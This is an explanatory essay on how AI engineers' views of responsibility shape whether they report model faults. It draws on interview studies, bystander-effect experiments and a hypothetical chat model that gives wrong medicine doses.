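# How engineers' beliefs about their own responsibility shape whether they report problems with AI models

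## What counts as reporting a model problem, and what does "responsible" mean?

At companies that develop AI models, practitioners (engineers, data scientists, researchers and product managers) test the models before release and monitor them afterwards. They are often the first to notice a problem with a model, sometimes weeks before any customer could. Whether they report it depends partly on whether they think doing so is their job.

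In a hypothetical case, an engineer tests a general-purpose chat model nine days before the company releases it, using 200 prompts that ask for the right dose of a common medicine. The model gives a wrong dose in 3 of its 200 answers, and one of those doses is ten times too high. The engineer doesn't have the authority to delay the release, but a few other people in the company do.

### Problems, reports and silence

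A model problem is behaviour that could harm people, or that differs from what the developer says the model does. The wrong doses are a model problem because they could harm people. If the company had advertised that its model declines to give doses, they would also differ from what it says the model does. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, defines a "flaw" as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of some policy, written or not, on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An "incident" is an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a "hazard" is something that may lead to an incident. The OECD policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* also distinguishes actual harms from potential dangers. The wrong doses are a flaw and a hazard, but not an incident, because no patient has seen them.

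An engineer who finds that a chat model has given three wrong doses of a medicine could respond in several ways. The engineer could file a bug ticket, an entry in the team's tracking software that asks a developer to fix a defect. The engineer could instead raise a safety concern, asking someone with authority over the release to decide whether the model is fit to go out. Or the engineer could object to the whole product, believing that a chat model should not answer medical questions at all, even if it gets 200 out of 200 right. The decision the engineer wants determines who has to hear about the problem. If the engineer files a ticket marked "low priority", a developer might patch the three answers while the release date stays the same and nobody checks any other medicine.

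Internal reporting means telling someone inside the organisation who could act on the problem. Academic definitions also depend on who is listening. The management scholar Elizabeth Morrison defined employee voice as communication to people "who might be able to take appropriate action", as quoted in *Investigating voice in action teams*. Near and Miceli's widely used definition of whistleblowing, which appears in the review *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, requires an audience that "may be able to effect action". Complaining to a colleague over lunch is therefore not a report unless the colleague could act on the problem.

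External reporting, or whistleblowing in everyday use, means telling a regulator, outside evaluator, journalist or the public without the employer's approval. Researchers and lawmakers define it differently. Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing also covers an employee who goes to the company's own board. The European Union's whistleblower directive, in its chapter *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, limits "external reporting" to reports made to the competent authorities and treats public disclosure separately. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur, so a reporter need not wait for harm. But much risky conduct breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. The definition by the anti-corruption group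 Transparency International, as described in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, covers hazardous activities as well as illegal ones, so it fits AI testing better.

Silence means having a concern and not passing it to anyone who could act on it. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect employees, separates silence from "low voice", which may only mean that an employee has nothing to say. An engineer who ran the 200 prompts and overlooked the errors would not be silent, because they had no concern to pass on. A company that only counts reports cannot tell silence from having nothing to say, since a month with few reports may mean that the model works well or that employees are afraid to speak up.

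People also keep silent for different reasons. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes "acquiescent" silence, where workers expect that speaking up would change nothing, from "quiescent" silence, where they fear what would happen to them. The same study describes a "deaf effect", in which workers speak up but the organisation neither listens nor acts. This is a different failure from silence, because an engineer who warns the release manager has reported the problem even if the model still ships on schedule.

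### Four senses of "responsible"

"I'm not responsible for that" can mean at least four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. It puts each claim in the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", so a speaker has to specify who is responsible and for what.

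Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. A person has it by being one of the causes of an outcome, however minor. Porter and colleagues propose a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The engineer in the example did not train the model and so did not cause the wrong doses. An engineer who had picked the faulty training data would also carry fault responsibility, which means having caused the problem and risking blame if it comes to light. Omissions can also pass the test. Suppose the model ships, a parent follows the tenfold dose, and a child falls ill. If speaking up would have stopped the release, the engineer's silence is one of the causes of the illness.

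Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a job or an assigned task. Porter and colleagues set four criteria for assigning such duties well: the duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer whose task is to deliver on time but who has a moral and legal duty to deliver something safe. In an earlier version of the work, they point out that a vague duty makes it easy to scapegoat someone for not doing it, and easy for that person to deny having had it. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, lists ways role responsibility fails, including duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. In the drug-dose case, perhaps no team owns medical answers, or two teams do and each relies on the other, or the duty is written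 in a planning document that the engineer has never opened.

A person who is legally liable can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. The most common route to liability in English-speaking legal systems is negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Nine days before release, nobody has been harmed, so nobody is liable for negligence yet. If harm does follow, the employer may be liable for its employee's negligence.

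Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an outcome, regardless of one's job description. Porter and colleagues attribute an outcome to a person who helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires a failure to meet a moral duty or an ordinary standard of care for others. The foresight condition matters especially for people who test models, because an engineer who has read the 200 answers can no longer plead ignorance the way a colleague who never looked at them can.

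Liability and moral responsibility also mostly concern who should answer for a past harm, while role responsibility is mostly a duty to prevent a future one. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, includes both past and present duties in its question about roles: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" The difference could matter a great deal for reporting, because an engineer who thinks about future patients has a reason to speak up, but one who thinks about a future inquiry may see a reason to leave no record that they knew about the problem.

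An engineer can accept responsibility in one sense and refuse it in another. The tester might say that medical safety belongs to a different team (no role responsibility) and still expect to feel guilty for years if a child were poisoned (moral responsibility). A colleague might file the report because a checklist requires it, then feel no blame for what follows because managers made the decision. The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, whose paper Rigley summarises, would add that a data scientist may have to answer for the bias that skewed a model's output without having to answer for the whole output.

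Some experimental evidence suggests that people separate these ideas. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), participants who judged human and AI advisers in bail decisions attributed task, authority, power and obligation more to the humans, but cause, blame, praise and liability about equally to both. The participants were judging others in a courtroom setting, so the result is only indirect evidence about how engineers see themselves. But it suggests caution with any survey that asks practitioners whether they are "responsible" for a model without defining the word.

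Felt responsibility is a person's own belief that it is up to them to act on a problem. It is distinct from the four senses, though it may rest on any of them or on none. The engineer may feel it because testing is the job, or because nobody else has read the answers. A person can also have a clear duty to report without feeling responsible.

### From seeing to reporting

Bibb Latané and John Darley developed a model to explain why witnesses to an emergency so often fail to help. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, decide that they are responsible for doing something, work out what to do, and then do it. If any step fails, the bystander doesn't help. Feeling responsible is the third step, so someone who feels responsible can still fail to act. Inaction also doesn't prove indifference. In *Bystander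 Intervention in Emergencies*, which describes their original experiment, Darley and Latané (1968) judged that the people who had not reported the emergency were still undecided and, if anything, more upset than those who had.

Researchers have since applied the model to workplaces. *Empowering bystanders* (Borthakur, Crockett and colleagues, 2026) applies it to bullying in universities, where witnesses often depend on the bully for funding or references. Many witnesses are unsure what counts as evidence or where to submit it. This is a problem at the model's fourth step and has little to do with conscience.

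The other model comes from the psychologist James Rest, who divided moral conduct into awareness that a situation has a moral side, judgement about what is right, intention to do it, and action. Felt responsibility is not a separate component. A small part of it belongs to awareness, which according to *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* includes noticing that one's own actions may affect others. Most of it falls between judgement and intention, since a person can sincerely judge that someone should hold a release but never form the intention to ask for that. The psychologist Augusto Blasi called the distance between moral reasoning and conduct the judgement-action gap. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* describes his proposal that the two are connected by moral identity, a self-image that includes obligation and responsibility.

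*Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, a 2026 paper by Pappas and Berne on teaching engineering ethics, cites reviews in which measures of moral judgement explained roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance in moral behaviour. So most of the difference between people who act and people who don't must come from something other than how well they reason about right and wrong.

Unlike Rest's model, Latané and Darley's has no separate step for deciding what is right, probably because nobody doubts that a person having a seizure needs help. Rest's model has no step for knowing how to help, though Pappas and Berne mention a proposal from nursing education to add one, the practical skill of carrying out a moral decision so that others accept it. A practitioner may be unsure about both, not knowing whether 3 errors in 200 justify a delay or whom to ask.

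Critics doubt that people move through such stages in order. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* places Rest's model in a rationalist tradition that was dominant until about two decades ago. *An Intuitive Model of Bystander Responses to Workplace Mistreatment* argues that witnesses often respond by quick recognition, and that some who do nothing never recognised the wrong. The criticism is fair as psychology, but the steps are still useful as a list of places where a report can fail, whatever order people take them in.

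### How the wrong doses could fail to reach anyone

The first of Latané and Darley's five steps is noticing the problem, which an engineer might not do. If an automatic script grades a model's answers and prints "98.5% correct", against a pass mark of 95%, the engineer may never open the three answers that failed.

Even if the engineer reads them, they may look like noise. Three in 200 is 1.5%, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The engineer could reasonably call that an ordinary error rate for a chat model and move on. But if users asked the model 10,000 such questions in a day, 1.5% would be 150 wrong doses. Whether the engineer does this multiplication may determine whether they treat the observation as a bug or a safety concern. In Rest's terms, the engineer needs awareness that patients are involved, and then a judgement that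 the risk warrants a delay.

The engineer may also not feel responsible for reporting the problem. Their assignment was to measure accuracy. They know or believe that a medical-safety team exists, and several colleagues have access to the same results, so they could naturally assume that one of these people has already raised the problem. They may also reason that any harm would be the user's fault because the product carries a "consult your doctor" notice. This is an example of what psychologists call moral disengagement.

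An engineer who thinks "this is up to me" still has to know what to do. The obvious step is to file a ticket, but it goes to a developer with no say over the release. A formal channel may exist but not cover the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which lets any employee raise concerns about potential violations of the framework or about how the company carries it out. A model that gives the wrong dose for a common medicine may not violate anything in such a document. The same evaluation notes that the company's policy on raising concerns doesn't guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation, which an engineer might well check before writing anything.

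The last step is to send the message. Pappas and Berne argue that people in organisations more often stay silent because they have weighed what they could lose by speaking than because they are cowardly. With nine days left, the engineer could expect a tense meeting and a reputation for holding up launches. They might wait until after the release to send the message, or make it so mild ("minor dosing inaccuracies in a small share of outputs") that no reader would consider stopping the launch.

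Even a clear message usually goes first to a team lead, who has to notice it, take it seriously, feel some duty to pass it on, know where to send it, and send it. If an observation had an 80% chance of getting through each of the engineer's five steps, and the steps were independent, it would get through all five about 33% of the time. Adding the same five steps for the team lead would lower that to about 11%. This is a rough calculation, because real steps are not independent and nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies. The person who can delay the release may see only one line in a list of known issues, "occasional numerical errors in medical answers", with no mention of the dose that was ten times too high.

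## Whom do AI engineers hold responsible for what their models do?

Since 2019, researchers have asked several thousand AI practitioners about ethics and responsibility, mostly in interviews. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 of these studies on "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, transparency and similar qualities of AI systems. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only two used controlled experiments, so the literature has much better evidence about what practitioners say than about what they do after finding a fault.

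The clearest trend in the review, which covers papers published up to August 2025, is rising awareness. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher brought them up, and some believed their work raised no such issues. A 2020 paper by Vakkuri and colleagues on AI projects in startup-like settings takes its title from one reply, "This is just a prototype". A developer who thinks this way puts off responsibility until there is a real product. If the prototype becomes the product, there may never be a point when anyone takes responsibility.

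Participants in more recent studies can usually explain why responsible AI matters, even if it isn't part of their job. More practitioners called fairness important in a 2024 survey than in a 2019 one, but this is weak evidence of a change because the two surveys recruited people differently. Vaast's study is more convincing because it re-interviewed practitioners in 2023 who had been interviewed in 2020, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But people who agree to a second interview about ethics are probably more interested in the subject than most.

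Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists and matters, whether or not the person has to do anything about it. An engineer could be fully aware in this sense without feeling responsible, and could still think that wrong drug doses are a matter for another team.

Most participants are Western, though the review's figures are inconsistent. In one place, 130 of the 161 papers include participants from the United States; in another, only 38% of studies recruited there and 14% in the United Kingdom. Only nine papers include anyone from Asia, where several studies found technically trained staff enthusiastic about progress and inclined to play down responsible AI. The findings below may not describe engineers in China or India well.

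### Lawmakers, companies and clients

Orr and Davis (2020) asked this question most directly in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*. They interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies, about how they made decisions and where ethics came in. Orr and Davis deliberately left "ethics" undefined. The participants described themselves as standing between more powerful bodies that decide what to build and users who decide what to do with it.

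Many of them put the law first. One public-sector participant said that an organisation's top priority was whether its use of data was legal, and that the ethics of that use were "nice to think about". Others relied on their employer. A private-sector participant praised the company as highly ethical and said that its motto, which the participant couldn't remember, guided the whole operation.

The third group was clients, which Orr and Davis define as anyone who commissions or oversees the work without doing the technical part, including senior executives and research funders as well as paying customers. One consultant said the team would refuse to do anything illegal, but otherwise "it's up to the client". Another participant complained that executives tell data scientists to maximise profits or clicks, give them no moral guidance, and are then surprised to find their advertisements on an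 extremist website.

This arrangement is weak because the client has the power to decide but only the practitioner understands the model. One participant said that accountability never came up in discussions with clients, because clients "don't understand what they don't understand". If that is right, holding the client responsible should give the practitioner a strong reason to report a fault to the client, who has no other way to learn of it. But the participants mostly described making technical decisions themselves and keeping non-technical people out of them.

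Regulation could weaken engineers' sense of responsibility by letting them leave matters to the law, but it could also strengthen it. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and many of them attributed this to the European Union's data protection law. In *Regulation, Responsibility and the Ethics of Developers*, Ehret surveyed about 30,000 technology professionals in 48 countries to test whether those in democracies take more responsibility for their products, even though they could leave it to the government. Ehret concluded that trustworthy, democratic government matters for ethical conduct in the profession. However, the survey recorded attitudes, and an engineer who strongly respects privacy law may still see no legal question when a chat model gives the wrong dose for a medicine.

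### Themselves, within limits

None of the Australian practitioners placed all the responsibility on others. One said that there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it", and choices about how to do it can harm people too. Another worried that designers make trade-offs "naively", guided by their own experience, without understanding how those trade-offs affect others. Orr and Davis call such practitioners "constrained autonomous agents" because they carry out other people's plans but accept responsibility for the technical work.

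*The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) draws on interviews held between February and October 2022 with 40 developers, including 16 who worked in North America, nine in Europe and nine in Africa. When asked whether they had been unsure at any point in the previous five years about the ethical thing to do with a dataset or model, 27 of the 37 who answered said yes.

The interviewer also asked the developers whether they could pause a project, or pull a module from production, so that someone could investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they could not. Of the 35 who answered whether developers in their role should have this power, 16 said yes, 18 said developers should be able to escalate the matter but not make the decision, and one said no.

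The developers were close to a consensus that developers should be allowed to raise a problem, but a person can believe this without believing that developers have to. They came nearer to describing a duty when they talked about seniority. They said a junior developer who found a problem should raise it, while a senior developer, or whoever had built the model, should act on it. In the drug-dose case, the tester would report the wrong answers and leave someone else to act on them.

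When discussing where they would take an ethical doubt, 15 developers named colleagues or team members, 11 named a manager or the management chain, and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics. These numbers aren't counts of reports, because developers who had never been in such a situation answered hypothetically, many gave more than one answer, and asking a colleague for advice isn't always a report.

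A few of the developers described times they had reported a problem. One had worked on a model that set credit limits for a bank's customers who had no credit history. The data showed that it lent much less to women than to men. The developer felt some responsibility for this and told a manager that it "might be weird". The manager replied, "it is what it is". Another developer, a data scientist, was fairly sure how to deal with an ethical problem, but the company had promised customers a release date and wouldn't allow the time. The data scientist complained to coworkers. In all, four of the 40 developers said that they had known the right thing to do but been unable to do it, and three of the four left their team or company as a result.

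Developers who accept responsibility also differ in what they take it to mean. Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?*, interviewed 17 AI developers about accountability, which in this research means having to justify themselves for the systems they build. Developers who judged actions mainly by their consequences tended to treat accountability as a mechanism for quality assurance, while those who thought mainly in terms of duties tended to treat it as a virtue that they, and even their systems, had to live up to.

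Both groups could have reason to report the three wrong doses, but they might do so differently. An engineer who thinks of accountability as quality assurance might log three failed test cases and consider the job done. One who thinks of it as a virtue might feel personally answerable for what happens to patients, and so keep asking until somebody with authority over the release answered. This is a guess about behaviour, since the interviews covered only how developers understood accountability and how it affected them.

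Some of the same researchers made a related distinction in *Elevating Developers’ Accountability* (Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). Using a quantitative study and interviews, they found that accountability for the process and accountability for the outcome are separate ideas in AI development. If a model scores 98.5% on 200 prompts but still gives one dose that is ten times too high, a tester who feels accountable only for the process has done everything required by running the prompts and recording the score, while one who feels accountable for the outcome has not. The researchers also found that arguments for either kind of accountability worked about equally well on developers when evidence supported them, which suggests that these views can change.

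### Users, later developers and the model itself

Some practitioners hold the model's users responsible. One of Orr and Davis's participants compared the work to making guns, where the maker supplies the tool and someone else decides to shoot. Several of the 40 developers in the 2022 interviews called an algorithm "just a tool" and said any unfairness came from the data or from how people applied it.

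The comparison with guns works better for misuse than for defects. Even a gunmaker who accepts no blame for a shooting should warn buyers about a gun that misfires. A wrong dose is closer to a misfire, because the patient has used the product as intended and can't see that anything is wrong. The practitioners who made this comparison were talking mainly about uses they couldn't control, and it isn't clear that they would say the same about an error they had found themselves.

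Others gave part of the responsibility to the model. The Australian participants pointed out that AI systems learn and change in ways their designers can't fully predict. One imagined a medical error that killed a patient, and said the developer might argue that the team had done a proper safety analysis and missed the fault only because the system was so complicated. That could be a reasonable defence against a charge of negligence, but an engineer who had found the fault couldn't reasonably use it.

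Researchers who work far from any product can also put off responsibility. At a research cluster in Germany, 21 people working on basic principles of intelligence, from doctoral students to professors, discussed their responsibility in seven focus groups during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many found it hard to say what effect their work might have on society. "We're not building the self-driving Tesla here", one doctoral student said. A professor thought that people working on later robots should consider the consequences, but claimed to have no role in that at present. The participants said that once results were published, companies, governments or the military could do what they liked with them. Some thought misuse was inevitable because it takes only one scientist in a hundred to go ahead.

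They did accept duties over their own conduct, such as running experiments ethically and communicating results openly. In the terms of the previous section, they accepted role responsibility for how they did research but mostly declined moral responsibility for its consequences. The setting may have affected their answers, because the interviewers worked at the same cluster and doctoral students spoke in front of the professors who supervised them. The researchers' position also differs from that of the product tester, who knows that the chat model goes on sale in nine days, while a researcher can honestly say that nobody knows what a new method will lead to in twenty years.

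### A specialist team, or nobody

Responsible AI work used to depend on individual enthusiasts. Deng and colleagues' review of 161 papers found that since about 2023 companies have increasingly assigned it to people with dedicated jobs, including responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. This probably makes it easier for an engineer to find someone to tell about a problem, but it may also make it easier to assume that someone else is already responsible for it. The review also reports that many of these teams have far too few staff, and more than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

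*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how data scientists at a technology organisation approached responsible AI (RAI) in 2023. The researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions and interviewed staff. The organisation had a committed governance team that wrote templates, coached data scientists and explained the purpose of each step, but the data scientists mostly ignored it. One developer said that she would use the assessment template only if she had to. Another team filled it in after the fact to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

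A data scientist who says that a project raises no concerns leaves nothing for specialists to do, whereas one who says "that's the governance team's job" accepts that there is something to be responsible for. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame for the belief that there are no concerns, because it has taught practitioners to associate responsible AI with race and gender bias. If a project has no obvious connection to either, they stop looking, so they may miss a safety or privacy problem.

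The researchers then tested whether this belief could change. They recruited 29 practitioners through advertisements about model evaluation in general, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about ethics. Two openly rejected responsible AI as hype or irrelevant. Six called it important but did little about it, seven followed their company's rules because the company enforced them, nine knew little but were willing to learn, and five were already advocates. The group was too small and selected to support reliable conclusions about the profession as a whole.

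Each participant looked for possible harms in a project of their own, first without help and then after reading short AI-generated stories about harms the system might cause. Some read plain stories, and others read stories that the researchers had designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. The group with plain stories spent 7.5 minutes on the first task and 8.3 on the second. The group with vivid stories went from 5.4 minutes to 16.6, and found an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group. Both groups did the task twice, so practice alone can't explain the difference between them.

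One participant, who worked on code generation, first said "I don't really believe in it" and that the risk of harm to society in that field was very low. After reading the stories, the participant agreed that a model could fit too closely to code written by English speakers, and admitted not having known that such problems counted as responsible AI. For this participant at least, thinking the issue didn't apply to their model was partly a mistaken belief about the model, which a good example could correct. The experiment lasted about an hour with a researcher present, and it measured how many harms people could think of, but not whether they would later report one.

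A model can also end up with no one responsible for it even when no one has refused responsibility. In *Engineers on responsibility*, Drage, McInerney and Browne (2024) used interviews from 2020 and 2021 with AI practitioners and other technology workers at one multinational company to identify three obstacles to responsibility. Business arrangements and AI products kept changing, the company struggled to give engineers an incentive to do routine maintenance, and personal and structural barriers kept people from taking ownership of a product and its effects. For example, an engineer might be willing to answer for a model at launch but have moved to another project by the time it starts to fail.

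The 27 AI engineers interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) often saw the questions in responsible AI guidelines as outside their agency, capability or responsibility.

### Which answers imply that the speaker should report?

Almost none of these researchers asked about reporting a particular fault. Orr and Davis asked how fairness and ethics entered into design. The German focus groups discussed best-case and worst-case scenarios, and Nahar and colleagues had people list possible harms. The 2022 interviews with 40 developers came closest because they included questions about pausing a project and seeking help, but the interviewer asked participants not to discuss specific projects. None of the researchers described a specific fault to practitioners, such as three wrong doses in 200 answers, and asked who should report it and to whom.

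Each answer's implications for reporting are therefore inferences. The table gives them for an engineer who has found a fault before release.

| Who the engineer holds responsible | Does it follow that the engineer should report the fault? |
|---|---|
| The engineer | Yes, unless the engineer can fix it alone and sees no reason to tell anyone |
| A manager | Yes, because the manager can't make a decision about an unknown fault |
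| A client | Yes, to the client or to whoever deals with the client |
| Users | Yes for a defect that users can't see, but not for deliberate misuse |
| A regulator or lawmaker | Only if the engineer thinks that a rule covers the fault |
| A specialist team | Yes, unless the engineer assumes that the team already knows |
| Nobody | No |

Engineers who hold someone else responsible usually still have to report the problem, because a manager, a client or a safety team can only take responsibility for the wrong doses after hearing about them. "It's up to the client" is a good reason for an engineer not to cancel the release, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the problem. Practitioners may well have combined the duty to decide with the duty to inform in their answers, because the interviews asked who was responsible for the ethics of a system without separating the two.

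Engineers can most easily stay silent about a problem when they hold the regulator or nobody responsible. An engineer who asks only whether something is legal may drop the matter if they find no rule against it. The data scientist who saw "no responsible AI concerns" is a harder case. Telling such a person that reporting is everyone's duty would probably achieve little, because they could agree and still see nothing to report.

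## What happens to responsibility when many people build one system?

A wrong answer from a chat model is rarely one person's work. Some people collected the training data, others trained the model (perhaps at a different company), and others adjusted it, tested it and decided to sell it. This makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible for the answer, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to call any of them morally responsible for it.

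People often blame whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. In his view, it is better to judge each official separately, by asking whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they had a good excuse.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at six sites. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers to accountability from her essay. One is many hands. The other three are that developers can dismiss bugs as unavoidable, that they can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and that companies can own software without being liable for the harm it does.

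The engineer who found the wrong doses could use several of these excuses. "It's just a bug" makes the errors sound normal, and "the model hallucinated" makes the model seem at fault. The bug excuse probably discourages reporting the most, because before anyone is hurt, an engineer can use it to decide there is nothing unusual to report.

### Harm upstream and downstream

Widder and Nafus (2023) give the most detailed account of many hands in AI development. Their 27 participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. Widder and Nafus trace much of what these engineers said about responsibility to modularity, the practice of building a large system from self-contained parts. An engineer can use someone else's part without knowing how it works inside. No one could build a large system otherwise, but the engineer may not know the part's faults, and its maker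 may never learn what people use it for.

Where engineers thought harm arose depended on where they worked in this supply chain. One researcher near the top, who had developed a general method for making models more accurate, was asked about worrying uses and could think of none beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant said they didn't even make the gun, and compared their work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else had turned into gun barrels.

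One engineer in the middle of the chain assembled machine-translation demos from open-source components. The engineer did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had written it. The engineer also saw no need to deal with biased translations, reasoning that whoever used the demo next would know about bias and that "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus thought the engineer was stating what seemed to be plain facts, not making excuses. The engineer had even begun the interview by apologising that such a simple project had little to offer research on ethics.

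Harm is easier to see near the bottom of the chain, where a product has known customers. But a technical lead whose company built virtual-reality services for the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with its customers, which let engineers "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The same person distrusted Facebook, which owned the platform those services ran on.

Widder and Nafus found that engineers consistently acknowledged harms but saw addressing them as someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team. They call this pattern dislocated accountability. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) restates the finding more broadly, saying that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

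The translation engineer's reasoning is sound for general risks but poor for particular faults. A competent colleague will know that translations can be biased, but not that this model gave a child ten times the right dose on prompt 143 unless somebody tells them. An engineer who is used to leaving general risks to the next person could easily treat a specific finding the same way.

Sometimes engineers cannot find a problem by checking only their own part of a system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers may keep what they know confidential, may not realise that they have created a risk, or may each supply a part that is safe until someone combines it with another. For example, a chat model might calculate doses correctly and a search tool might fetch the right leaflet, so both test teams could truthfully say that their part worked. Used together, the two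 might still confuse a dose per day with a dose per kilogram.

The division of labour also affected who did ethics work. One engineer said nobody had allocated time for it. A user-experience researcher thought that someone who talked to customers might fill in the ethics assessment better than an engineer, but said "it was not my role". Some teams had contractors write model cards, which describe a model's performance and limits. Contractors may be badly placed to report serious problems, since they often have the least authority and job security.

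Engineers sometimes looked beyond their own part of the system. One participant looked through training videos from a client that wanted to track the movements of garment workers, and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She worried that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. This probably spared those workers, but the client could have hired another team that did not know what she had seen. Widder and Nafus suspect she may have been the only person who had looked at the data.

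They suggest three ways forward:

- **Work within modularity.** A manager would define which ethical tasks belong to engineers, designers, sales staff and lawyers. Model cards would travel with a model from company to company, and each developer would add what they knew about its flaws. This is the easiest change to make, but knowledge would still flow mainly downstream.
- **Strengthen the connections between modules.** Contracts could require model cards, customers could routinely question suppliers about their data, and companies could make sure that developers hear about past incidents. Information would flow in both directions.
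- **Reject modularity.** Developers would build a system with the people it affects, for one purpose. In one of their examples, a team in North Carolina held weekly meetings with community health workers for 19 months to design a patient intake form. This is slow, and it is unclear how such a team should choose the general-purpose tools it still needs.

Strengthening the connections would help most with the wrong doses if the company had licensed its model from another developer, because the tester would then have a way to report the finding to the people who could retrain the model. None of these proposals offers much help to an engineer whose manager doesn't want to hear about a problem. The evidence for the proposals comes from interviews about how people see their work, so it can't show how many faults went unreported because of modularity.

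### What witnesses do when others are present

When a system is divided into modules, engineers have a reason to think that a problem is someone else's. Even when several people see the same problem, each may feel less responsible for it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

Darley and Latané tested the idea with psychology students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and talked with others over an intercom about the strains of college life. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later stammered, called for help, choked and went silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure to an assistant down the hall.

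Of the students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85% reported it before the victim's voice was cut off. This fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students, but the effect was large. After six minutes, everyone in the first group had reported the seizure, compared with 62% of the last group.

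Darley and Latané proposed several explanations. Each witness has only a share of the responsibility, can expect only a share of the blame, and can suppose that somebody else is already dealing with the emergency. The students said that the other witnesses had not influenced them. If people can't detect this effect in themselves, asking engineers whether they rely on colleagues to report problems may not reveal much.

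Students' scores on a social responsibility questionnaire also did not predict how quickly they helped. With only about 65 students, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an engineer who generally takes responsibility seriously will feel responsible for a fault that five colleagues can also see.

A larger group has more people who might help, which could make up for each person's reluctance. If the witnesses acted independently, the chance that at least one would report the seizure before it ended would be about 85%, whether there were one, two or five witnesses. But five would be slower to help. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds there was about a 50% chance that a lone witness would have helped, while nobody in a group of five would have.

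That calculation assumes that all five heard the seizure. In the experiment there were no other witnesses, so when a student relied on others to report it, nobody did. The same could easily happen in an AI company. Ten people may have access to a page of test results that only one has read. If that person assumes the others have read it too, they will be as reluctant to report a problem as someone in a large group, but nobody else will know about it.

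Later research supports the effect on individuals, but it is usually smaller than in 1968. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. If half of lone witnesses would help, an effect of that size would mean roughly 36% would help when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, which people recognise more quickly as emergencies, and when the bystanders weren't strangers. Engineers usually know their colleagues, which should weaken the effect, but a wrong number in a spreadsheet doesn't look like an emergency.

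People in real emergencies can be more likely to get help than the experiments suggest. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. Philpot and colleagues also note that later research has questioned the story that 38 neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese without helping, which inspired the 1968 experiment.

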